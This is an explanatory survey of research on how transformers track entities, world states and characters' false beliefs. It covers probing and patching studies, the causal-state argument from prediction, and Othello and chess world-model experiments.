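# Entity tracking, world-state tracking and belief attribution in transformers

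## State tracking, belief attribution and the argument that joins them

State tracking is the ability to work out the current condition of something from a sequence of events that change it. For example, someone who reads in a novel that a letter was in a desk and that the maid then burned it can infer that the letter is no longer there. Belief attribution is the ability to work out what someone takes to be true, including when they are wrong. If the master of the house was out when the maid burned the letter, the reader can infer that he still thinks it is in the desk. Psychologists have studied belief attribution for decades as a core part of "theory of mind", and researchers now test both abilities in language models.

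State tracking and belief attribution look related because, to say what the master thinks, the reader seems to need only the same record of events, minus the one he missed. The special-case claim is that belief attribution is an instance of the state tracking that predicting text requires anyway. This matters because some proposals for safer AI would build systems that do not model people. If a system that can track ordinary facts can therefore also attribute beliefs, it would be hard to prevent it from modeling people without making it worse at much else.

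### Two tasks

Entity tracking is state tracking for the people and things that a text mentions. *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) introduced the boxes task, which has become the standard test. A short text lists the contents of seven boxes, then describes up to twelve operations that add, remove or move objects. In an example from *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the apple starts in Box 0 and the peach in Box 1. Someone puts a watch into Box 1 and removes a jar from Box 2. The text then ends with "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the ..." A correct continuation names the peach, the watch and the apple. No single sentence in the text gives that answer, and removing the jar doesn't affect it.

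Some items are much easier because no operation affects the box in question, so a model can copy the answer from the opening list. For this reason, *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) reports accuracy separately for each number of operations that affect the box. The format is also closer to a computer program than to a story, and *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) argues that ordinary narrative requires a different, more implicit kind of updating.

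The usual test of belief attribution is the Sally-Anne story. Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the ball to a box. The question is where Sally will look for the ball when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally missed the change. The ball is in the box in the world state, which is what is true in the story regardless of who knows it. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) tested autistic children with this story in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, using a puppet-play method from the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. A false-belief task is a story in which a character misses a change, followed by a question about what the character thinks or will do.

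A language model can be tested without asking it a question. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) stop a story at a phrase such as "Dave looks for the book in the" and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two locations. Their measure is log₂(p(start) / p(end)), where "start" is the first location and "end" the last. The correct value is above zero if Dave missed the move, and zero or below if he saw it. The stories in which he saw it are an important control, because a model that always favoured the first location would get every false-belief story right without tracking who knew what, but would fail all the others.

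### Prediction and the inside of a transformer

Developers don't have to teach a language model either task. They train it on large quantities of text to predict the next token from the tokens so far (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). A token is a word, a punctuation mark or a fragment of a word. At each point the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average of −log p(next token | all earlier tokens), which is small when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. Developers usually train the model further afterwards, for example to follow instructions, but the first and longest stage contains no labels for boxes or beliefs. If tracking arises in that stage, it does so because it helps the model predict the next token.

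Almost all current language models are transformers, and a few facts about that design are enough for what follows. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, write the update as

r(next layer) = r(this layer) + Attn + MLP

where r is the vector at one position, MLP is the output of a small network that works on that position alone, and Attn is the output of the attention heads. An attention head moves information from earlier positions to later ones. It computes a "query" vector at the later position and a "key" vector at each earlier one, and it takes most from the positions whose keys best match the query. The vectors are long enough to hold many kinds of information at once, in different directions.

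Information flows only from earlier positions in the text to later ones. When the model processes the word "apple" in the boxes text, the question has not yet specified a box, and nothing later in the text can change what the model computes at that position. The model can store something there that may be useful later, or it can leave the work until the question arrives. Similarly, it processes the mention of the basket in the Sally text before anything indicates that the question will be about what she thinks.

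### What the methods can show

A right answer is weak evidence about how a model reached it, as the boxes that nobody touches make plain. Researchers therefore look inside.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a variable from a network's internal activations. Tang and colleagues trained one for each of 100 objects, to predict from the vector at the final word "the" whether that object is in the queried box. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple classifier can extract. Overall accuracy can be misleading, however, because a box in their data holds at most three of the 100 objects, so a probe that always predicted "absent" would be right at least 97% of the time. Tang and colleagues therefore also score the probes only on objects mentioned in the text. As a baseline, they trained another set of probes to detect only whether an object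 was mentioned. Probes cannot establish whether the model uses the information they detect.

Activation patching intervenes on a model's activations to test whether they affect its answer. The experimenter runs the model on two texts, copies some of the activations from one run into the other and checks whether the answer changes. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, describe a simple case. A model reads that Anna believes the cup is blue, and when it has to complete what Anna thinks, it answers "blue". The experimenters then run it on a second text in which the colour is red. They copy only the part of the activations that lies along a small set of directions from this run into the first, at the moment of answering. The model now answers "red", so those directions control the answer. Steele and colleagues acknowledge that a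 search for directions that change an answer may find some that the model does not normally rely on. To guard against this, they compare their effects with those of random directions and add further tests.

Ablation deletes or overwrites a component to see which abilities the model loses. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) did something similar with individual weights. They identified the weights that most affect performance on false-belief tasks, excluded those that also matter most for general language modelling, and overwrote the remaining ones with an average value. Changing as little as 0.001% of the parameters markedly lowered the belief scores. In most of the models it also lowered scores on a broad multiple-choice exam, and it harmed the ability to reproduce an input sequence accurately, so the damage was not specific to belief attribution. This could mean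 that belief attribution depends on general abilities, or only that the chosen weights support something all these abilities rely on. Wu and colleagues trace the damage to how the model encodes token positions, which favours the second explanation.

### The argument

The case for expecting belief attribution to be hard to remove can now be set out in five premises.

1. Predicting text well requires tracking the states that shape it.
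2. Transformers trained on prediction do track those states.
3. A character's belief can be computed as such a state.
4. Transformers compute it with the same components that they use for other states.
5. Components that general competence shares cannot be removed selectively.

Therefore belief attribution is hard to suppress alone.

Premise 2, which is about actual systems, does not follow automatically from premise 1, which is about the task. A model can predict most text quite well without tracking everything that would help, and Kim and Schuster concluded from their early experiments that training on text alone was not enough for models to show entity tracking. Together, the two premises imply that removing fact tracking would harm a model's performance. Otherwise, a developer could delete all of it, including belief attribution, without losing anything useful.

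Premise 3 is a claim about computation, and its truth does not depend on transformers. A procedure in *LongProc* (2025), a benchmark of long step-by-step tasks, illustrates it. At each step of a story, the procedure records where the character is, where the object is, whether the character sees the object, and where the character now believes it to be. The recorded belief changes only when the character sees the object move. If the procedure is run on the Sally-Anne story, Sally's belief entry stays at "basket" while the object's location entry changes to "box". Nothing about this bookkeeping is especially mental, although the step that determines what a character sees may involve much more than the procedure spells out.

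Testing premise 4 requires interventions inside trained models, because correct answers and successful probes cannot establish it. Premise 5 is the strongest claim of the five because it rules out any selective removal. A single clean removal would refute it, but a failed attempt, such as Wu and colleagues', supports it only to the extent that the attempt was a good one.

### Three readings of "special case"

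Much of the argument's appeal comes from the ambiguity of "special case". The phrase can mean that belief attribution reduces to state tracking, so that a procedure for tracking states would answer belief questions if given the right inputs (premise 3). It can also mean that a model uses the same parts for both tasks (premise 4), or that those parts are inseparable, so that nobody can remove one ability and leave the other (premise 5). Premise 3 can be true without premise 4, and premise 4 without premise 5.

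It is easy to overstate how far belief attribution reduces to state tracking. *A Notion of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models* (2024) calls state tracking necessary for correct belief tracking, and Rivière and colleagues regard the ability to report the plain facts of a scene as a likely prerequisite. Neither claim implies that belief tracking is only a kind of state tracking. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, tried to measure the difference between the two by having an external program record the states for the model. Scores on belief benchmarks rose substantially, which suggests that much of what those benchmarks test is parsing and record-keeping, but some errors remained even when the record was correct.

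Even if belief attribution can be reduced to state tracking, the same mechanism need not perform both. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control task that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990, in which Sally takes a Polaroid of the ball in the basket before Anne moves it, and the child is asked where the ball will be in the picture. The task has the same structure as the false-belief story, with an out-of-date photograph in place of an out-of-date belief. Researchers wanted to give it to autistic children because a child might pass one task and fail the other, which would make no sense if a shared structure guaranteed a shared mechanism.

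Something similar can happen inside a transformer, even when the story involves no minds. An object can get into a box through the opening list or through a later "put" operation, and the model must link it to the box either way. Tang and colleagues found that the attention heads that make this link in the two cases hardly overlap, although they seem to serve the same function. In both cases, however, the model uses equivalent directions in the residual stream to pass on the object's position in the text. Whether the model uses "the same components" depends on whether one counts heads or directions, and premise 4 does not specify which.

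Shared parts may also be separable. The directions that Steele and colleagues patched encode a colour whether it is the real one or the one Anna believes, and changing them shifts the model's answers about reality and about her belief roughly equally. They call these directions a value slot. At the point of the question they found other directions, which they call routers, that select whether the model reads out the believed colour or the real one. The router for belief is largely distinct from the router for reality. Deleting the slot would presumably damage both answers, but deleting only the belief router might spare the answer about reality, in which case premise 4 would be true of the slot and premise 5 would fail. Their texts are short templates, mostly about colours, so it is still unclear how deleting the belief router would affect a model reading a novel.

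## Why predicting text rewards keeping track of hidden facts

Premise 1 is that predicting text well requires tracking the states that shape it. For example, Anne might move Sally's ball from the basket to the box in two stories. Sally is out of the room in the first story and watches in the second. Both stories continue "Sally came to get her ball. She looked in the". If stories follow the character's belief 90% of the time, the next word is "basket" with probability 0.9 after the first story and 0.1 after the second, and otherwise it is "box".

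A predictor that is in the same internal state after both stories must give the same probabilities after both. If the stories are equally common, the best it can do is give each word a probability of 0.5, and its loss, −log₂ p, then averages 1 bit. A predictor that tells the stories apart can match the true odds, which lowers the average to 0.47 bits. Treating the two stories as one therefore adds 0.53 bits to the average loss at this word.

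The same reasoning applies to any two histories. If they lead to the distributions P₁ and P₂ over the next token, and occur in proportions w and 1 − w, merging them costs

H(wP₁ + (1 − w)P₂) − wH(P₁) − (1 − w)H(P₂)

where H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p. A mixture of two different distributions always has more entropy than the two have on average, so the cost is zero only when P₁ and P₂ are identical. A predictor with the lowest possible loss must therefore respond differently to any two histories that make different words likely. In the example the ball is in the same place both times, so a record of the world state alone would not separate the stories.

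### Causal states

Computational mechanics, a theory that the physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young began in *Inferring statistical complexity* (1989), extends this argument from the next token to the whole future. Its central notion is the causal state. Two histories belong to the same causal state if and only if

P(future | history 1) = P(future | history 2)

for every possible future of every length. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that knowing the causal state is as good for prediction as knowing the entire history. Any other way of sorting histories that predicts equally well may split a causal state into smaller groups, but it cannot merge two of them, except for histories that have probability zero. Of all these equally good sortings, the causal states also need the least memory, which Shalizi and Crutchfield measure by the entropy of the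 states.

A character's false belief is part of the causal state whenever it changes the probability of any later text, however far ahead. When Anne moves the ball, the next few words may be equally likely whether or not Sally is in the room, but the two histories already belong to different causal states if Sally might look for the ball in a later chapter. If no possible continuation depends on what Sally knows, an optimal predictor can discard the difference.

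The theorems don't specify how a predictor distinguishes between histories. It might store "Sally thinks the ball is in the basket", or it might store only "Sally left before the move" and infer her belief when needed. The theorems also concern predicting futures of every length. A predictor of only the next ten tokens could treat two histories as the same if their futures differ only after the tenth token. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) explains why training on the next token can still reward keeping such distinctions. A distinction that doesn't affect the next token may affect a later one, and a predictor that has discarded it will then do worse.

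This explanation fits a recurrent network best, because it passes a single state from each token to the next and cannot recover what it drops. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is much less obvious. A transformer can attend to every earlier position in its context, so it can still retrieve the fact that Sally left from the text. Strictly, the activations that lead to "basket" need to differ from those that lead to "box" only when the model makes that prediction.

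### What a false belief is worth

An optimal predictor must track beliefs that matter to the text, but how much a real one gains by doing so depends on how often they matter and on what it would predict otherwise. The following figures are invented, as an illustration. Keep the assumption that the story follows the believed location 90% of the time, and compare a predictor that matches those odds with one that follows the facts and puts 90% on the actual location:

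- matching the odds: −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits
- following the facts: −0.9 log₂ 0.1 − 0.1 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 3.005 bits

The difference is about 2.54 bits, which is a large error for a single token. But if only one token in 100,000 is like this, the average gain from getting it right is about 0.000025 bits per token.

Even this figure overstates the benefit of belief tracking, because training would push a network that couldn't track beliefs to hedge rather than stay confidently wrong. Compared with a predictor that gives each location a probability of 0.5, the gain is the 0.53 bits from the opening example, which averages about 0.000005 bits per token.

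A network may also get most of the gain from simpler cues. Suppose nine in ten of these stories contain an obvious cue, such as a sentence saying that the character left the room before the move. A network that responds to that cue gets nine-tenths of the gain without any general record of who knows what. Such a record would help only with the remaining tenth, where a character might watch through a window or hear about the move from a friend.

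Still, a trillion tokens of training text would contain ten million tokens of this kind, so a large model would not lack examples. The assumed rate may also be too low, because beliefs affect what characters say, ask, hide and find surprising, as well as where they look for things. Training therefore does reward tracking beliefs, but probably only weakly compared with getting grammar, topic and common facts right, and a network has to use the same parameters for all of these.

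### Belief states in small transformers

Whether trained networks keep the distinctions that the theory calls for is easiest to test on data whose hidden facts the experimenter controls. Shai and colleagues generated such data with hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a machine with a few hidden states that emits a token each time it makes a move, with fixed probabilities for each move and token. A predictor sees only the tokens. The best it can do is to keep a probability for each hidden state and revise these probabilities as tokens arrive. Shai and colleagues call the set of probabilities a belief state, and Bayes' rule gives its update:

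η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**)

Here η is the old belief state, written as a row of probabilities. T(x) is a table of the probabilities of moving from each hidden state to each possible next one while emitting the token x. **1** is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to one.

The term "belief state" refers to the predictor's own uncertainty about the machine, not to a belief that the predictor attributes to anyone. These machines contain nobody who could hold a belief, but a story about Sally would. The hidden state would then include both where the ball is and where Sally thinks it is, and the belief state would be the predictor's probabilities for each combination. After a clearly told false-belief story, the predictor could assign almost all the probability to one combination, in which Sally is wrong about where the ball is.

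One of the machines in the paper emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, over and over. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the next digit is the random one. Someone who sees "10" can't tell whether the 1 or the 0 was random. In both cases the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit following it is certain to be 0 if the reader saw "01", and is 1 with probability 0.75 if the reader saw "10". The two belief states therefore differ even though they give the same prediction for the next token.

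For the main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a machine called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the tokens A, B and C. An ideal observer's belief state consists of three probabilities, one for each hidden state. They add up to one, so each belief state can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the points for Mess3 form a fractal. After training a small transformer on the machine's output, they looked for this fractal in its residual stream, a vector of 64 numbers. They used linear regression to fit the equation b ≈ Wa + c, where a is the vector and b is the ideal observer's belief state after the same input. The fractal appeared in a two-dimensional plane of the activations. It also appeared when they fitted the equation to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, every point collapsed to the centre of the triangle,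 so the regression alone did not produce the fractal.

Mess3 is a limited test because its next-token probabilities determine its belief states, so a network that represented only those probabilities would produce the same picture. A second machine, which emits two random bits and then a bit that depends on both, avoids this problem because many of its 36 belief states share the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the transformer's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), and matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The full pattern appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined all the layers. They also mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves this task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Optimal prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that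 a linear probe will succeed, and we know only from experiments that ordinary training leads to representations that such a probe can read.

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended this work to a setting closer to stories with characters. They trained small transformers on the joint behaviour of artificial agents. Each agent's memory changes with what it perceives, and its actions become what another agent perceives. The transformers kept their probabilities about each agent's memory in a separate part of the residual stream. When the experimenters replaced the part for one agent with a value from a different sequence, the prediction moved about 98% of the way to what the new value implied, although this did not work for every kind of agent they tried.

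Separate records also need fewer dimensions. For N agents that pass signals around in a circle, separate records need 8N dimensions, while a single joint record needs 9^N − 1, so three agents need 24 dimensions instead of 728. A predictor that keeps a separate record of each agent's memory has some of the structure that belief attribution needs, although the beliefs are still the transformer's own, and each agent's memory is one of a few abstract states rather than an opinion about where a ball is. The saving depended on seeing what every agent did. In another experiment, hiding one agent's actions raised the number of dimensions an ideal observer needs from 8 to about 22, because the observer could no longer treat the agents separately. Stories leave out most of what their characters do, so the separation may not carry over to stories.

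### From the optimal predictor to a trained network

The machines in Shai and colleagues' experiments had three to five hidden states. For natural language, the researchers expect that a full belief state would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a language model would have to compress it. If training keeps the distinctions that reduce the loss most, it will drop the ones that rarely matter, which could include some needed to track false beliefs.

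The design of transformers imposes further constraints. Bayes' rule updates a belief state one token at a time, but attention processes many positions in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found that small transformers carry out a partial version of the update that fits this parallel design. By building the limits of attention into the equations for optimal prediction, they could predict the shapes in the activations in detail. Having a fixed number of layers also places proven limits on how long a chain of state changes a transformer can follow.

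In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six ordinary open language models. They gave each one 20,000-token prompts generated by 40 hidden Markov models, most of which they had designed so that the language models were unlikely to have seen them. Linear probes recovered the belief states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. Writing a different belief state into the activations moved the predictions towards those implied by that state, whereas writing in a random one did not.

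The predictions were less impressive. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the larger models, typically predicted about as accurately as a predictor that remembers only the last three to five tokens. Balcells and colleagues found that the activations usually held more of the relevant information than the output reflected, which helps explain why the predictions were not better. A network can therefore hold a detailed record of a hidden state and make only partial use of it. The researchers chose processes that the models could already predict well, so other processes might give weaker results.

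*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports a similar result. A hidden variable with eight states steered one language model's writing, and a second model, the student, was trained on the resulting documents. A linear fit could read the belief state from the student's activations, but it was a noisier version of the ideal observer's. The student's R² was only about 0.08 higher than that of a control model that had seen the eight states as often as the student had. The paper attributes this difference to the student having learned how each state constrains the next. Much of a good fit can therefore come from recognising the current state by its surface signs, just as a network could recognise a false-belief story by the sentence in which someone leaves the room.

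The amount of data matters for the same reason. At the hypothetical rate of one token in 100,000, a corpus of 100 million tokens would contain 1,000 relevant tokens, and only 100 of them would lack the plain sign. A network trained on so little text could reach nearly its lowest possible loss using only the shortcut.

### Competent action and world models

A separate line of theory starts from successful action rather than prediction. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to n sub-goals. Its chance of reaching any of them is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then recover the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

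√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, the agent must choose between two goals. Either the action leads to the chosen outcome at most k times in a long series of attempts, or it does so more than k times. The agent's first move shows which goal it is pursuing, and a competent agent will pursue the more likely one. Repeating the choice with different values of k shows where the agent switches, which gives an estimate of P. If P is 0.5, the estimate for an agent with n = 51 and δ = 0.1 is off by at most about 0.11.

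"World model" here means a set of probabilities for what follows each action. Other researchers use the term differently, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous". The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment. This seriously limits its relevance here, because nobody can see a character's belief directly, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) has since extended the result to environments that the agent sees only in part, and to agents that choose partly at random. Both theorems concern agents with goals, but a language model that has only learned to predict text need not be one.

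Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no world model if its goals concern only the immediate result of its next action. This result doesn't apply to next-token prediction, though that may sound equally short-sighted. The agent only has to pick an action, whereas a language model's loss depends on the probabilities it assigns, so the model must distinguish any histories that call for different probabilities.

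The error bound suggests a closer parallel with text prediction. With the same n and δ, it allows an error of about 0.02 for an event whose probability is 0.01, so an agent can meet the theorem's standard of competence while treating that event as impossible. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with imperfect success or limited horizons need to learn only the more common transitions. Similarly, a language model may be able to predict text well despite false beliefs that rarely affect the next word.

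## World models in networks trained on board games

It is hard to check on ordinary text whether transformers trained on prediction track the states that shape the text, because nobody has a complete record of what is true in a novel at each word. In a board game, however, a short program can work out the exact board at any point from the moves and the rules. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed training language models on chess for this reason. An experimenter can train a transformer only on game transcripts, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board, and then compare its internal representations with the actual board.

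Othello suits this purpose because its transcripts show little of the board's state directly. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 grid. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the mover's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc on C4 may change colour several times, although C4 appears only once in the transcript. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that whether a move is legal depends on discs across the entire board, not on any simple feature of the previous move.

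### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in games of Othello. They trained a synthetic version on 20 million generated games made of random legal moves, and a championship version on games from a collection of about 140,000 played by people who were mostly trying to win. On new games, the move that the model rated most probable was illegal 0.01% of the time for the synthetic version, 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they trained another version without any games that open with C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02%.

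They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% or so on an untrained network. A slightly more powerful probe, a neural network with one hidden layer, got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that such a probe might itself compute the board instead of reading it from the network. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so it cannot compute the board from just any record of the moves. But training might have put the moves into a form from which the probe can compute the board more easily, even if the network never uses a board.

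Li and colleagues therefore edited the board. They picked a square and adjusted the activations until the probe reported a different colour there, using repeated steps of

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where x is the activation vector at the latest move, α is the step size and L measures how far the probe's output is from the edited board. They repeated this at each layer from the middle of the network upwards, because later layers tended to restore the original colour. If the edited board has N legal moves, the network's N most probable moves should now be those. Without the edit, the predictions contained 2.68 errors on average, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out. With the edit, they contained 0.12.

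The test also worked on boards that no legal game can produce, where the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the most persuasive part of the experiment, because the network cannot have learned the legal moves for such a board from any transcript.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained on the wrong categories. A linear probe trained to label squares "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player about to move, was right on up to 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for "black", "white" and "empty". A disc's colour depends jointly on whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and a linear probe is bad at combining the two. A linear probe is very unlikely to have computed the board itself, which largely answers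 the worry that Li and colleagues' probes had done so. Editing also became simpler, and adding the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square to the residual stream cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

A failed probe may mean only that the experimenter chose the wrong variable. The same risk applies when probing a language model for beliefs. For example, the model might encode only whether Sally's information is up to date, and not that she thinks the object is in the basket.

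Later work suggests that the result isn't limited to one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and used an unsupervised method to recover the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

### Estimating a player's skill

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained transformers to predict the transcripts of 16 million chess games between people, one character at a time. Unlike randomly generated games, these can contain information about the players. The larger network, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting. Linear probes correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network.

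Karvonen also deleted a piece that the network was about to move from the network's internal record of the board. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. Most of the illegal moves made without the edit were attempts to move the missing piece. The deletion also made the network's record of other pawns less distinct.

Strong and weak players choose different moves in the same position, so a network can predict moves better if it estimates how good the players are. The transcripts don't include ratings. Karvonen trained a linear probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the trained network and 69.3% on an untrained one.

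To test whether the chess network's estimate of player skill affected its play, Karvonen subtracted its average activations over 2,000 low-skill games from its average over 2,000 high-skill games, then added or subtracted the resulting vector while the network played Stockfish. From the normal starting position, subtracting the vector lowered the win rate from 69.6% to 11.9%, whereas adding it raised the rate only to 72.3%. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding it raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%.

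A drop in strength is weak evidence by itself, because almost any damage to a network makes it play worse, although over 98% of this network's moves stayed legal. The improvement is stronger evidence. Karvonen suggests that the random moves made the players look weak, so the network predicted the moves that weak players would make. The skill probe supports this explanation, because it classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill.

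Of the board-game results, this one comes closest to belief attribution, because the hidden fact is about an agent rather than the board. The network infers this fact from what the agent does, and had no labels for it during training. It seems to have learned the fact because it affects what is likely to come next, as the argument from optimal prediction suggests.

Estimating a player's skill doesn't require attributing beliefs to the player. Skill is a general tendency to play well or badly. A belief has content that may be false, so attributing one requires representing the board as the player believes it to be, separately from the actual board. This is rarely useful in chess, because both players can see every piece. A player who loses a queen may have overlooked a bishop, but an estimate of skill predicts how often such mistakes happen without any record of what the player overlooked.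 Karvonen's vector also contrasts whole games, so it doesn't show that the network keeps a separate estimate for each player, as it would need to do for two characters who know different things.

### Many local rules

The edits show that a network uses its internal board representation, but not how it computes that representation. The 2024 LessWrong post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argues that Othello-GPT probably relies on many independent rules, each for a small part of the board, rather than the single rule a programmer would write for trapping discs on any square and in any direction. The evidence did not rule out that the network has a compact algorithm as well. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, which came out of a bachelor's thesis, describes rules of this kind, each of which applies when a particular number of one player's discs lie in a particular direction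 before a disc of the other player.

Nanda and colleagues had already found signs that the network has more than one way to predict legal moves. They compared the layer where the full board first became readable with the layer where the network first had the correct set of legal moves. If the network always computed the board first, the board should appear in the earlier layer. In the second half of the game, the legal moves often appeared first. Most squares are full by then and many of the empty ones are legal, so simpler cues may be enough. Yet editing the network's representation of the board in this part of the game still changed the predictions, cutting the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network was still using the board.

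Local rules may be a sensible solution for a transformer. Applying up to 60 moves one after another would take about one layer per move, and Othello-GPT has eight layers. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that a collection of local rules, with attention combining information from different moves, may be close to the best that this design allows. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) also treats local rules as compatible with a board representation. It searches for neurons that follow rules, and it describes the network as first updating a board and then using it to predict legal moves.

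This objection therefore doesn't refute premise 2, because the rules together produce a representation of the board that the predictions depend on. The Othello results support premise 4, that a transformer uses the same components for beliefs as for other states, less than they might seem to. A network with one general procedure for updating facts could plausibly apply it to Sally's beliefs too, but a network with hundreds of narrow rules could just as well learn separate rules for beliefs, which it might be possible to remove.

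### Tests of coherence

A network can also make good predictions without having a coherent model of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a simplified version of Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a predictor that ignores the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7 will make legal moves in more than 99% of positions, because a column is rarely full.

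Vafa and colleagues therefore designed tests that cover more than the next move. They count a network as accepting a continuation if it gives every token in the continuation a probability above 0.01.

- *Compression* takes two histories that lead to the same state. The network fails if it accepts some continuation after one history but not after the other.
- *Distinction* takes two histories that lead to different states, and looks at the shortest continuations that are legal after the first but not the second. Recall is the share of these that the network also tells apart. Precision is the share of the differences the network draws that are real.

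The tests resemble the definition of causal states, except that they depend on which futures are possible, not on how probable each is. Vafa and colleagues applied them to the two versions of Othello-GPT and to transformers they had trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan.

| Training data | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
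| Taxi: random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello: championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello: synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The taxi network trained on shortest routes did well on the usual measures. Nearly all its turns were legal, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible, and a probe could read the current intersection from its activations 91% of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues forced it to take its least favoured legal turn 1% of the time, the share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 66%, and when they did so 10% of the time, it fell to 6%. Even the network trained on random walks implied a map of Manhattan with impossible streets.

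The model trained on synthetic Othello games passes all three tests, which supports the original Othello result. The model trained on championship games fails badly, which may be partly because it had far fewer games to learn from. Variety in the training data also matters, because random games and random walks reach states that purposeful players and drivers avoid, and so reveal more of the rules.

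A low compression score isn't always a fault, however, because the same board can arise from strong or weak play, and a network that estimates skill should then predict different moves. Predicting human moves therefore depends on more than the board, just as predicting what a character will do in a false-belief story depends on more than the ball's location. But skill cannot explain why the championship network made illegal moves. When random legal moves replaced 10% of its own, it completed only 5% of games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the synthetic version.

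In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict Othello moves uses the board state when it learns a new task. They gave every Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few examples, and repeated this with many sets of labels. A network that uses the board state should predict the same label for two move histories that lead to the same board, and should often predict different labels when the boards differ. The transformer scored 0.703 on the first measure and 0.624 on the second, where 1 is perfect. A transformer with no previous training on Othello scored 0.708 and 0.843, so learning to predict moves had not improved either score.

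In a related experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output the board itself. Even when a predicted board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true one. They conclude that the networks recover "enough of" the board to work out the next move. This is consistent with the editing experiments, which test what a network's existing predictions depend on, not what it will learn from a few new examples. But it is a reason not to assume that a record built for one purpose will be available for another, such as working out what a character believes.

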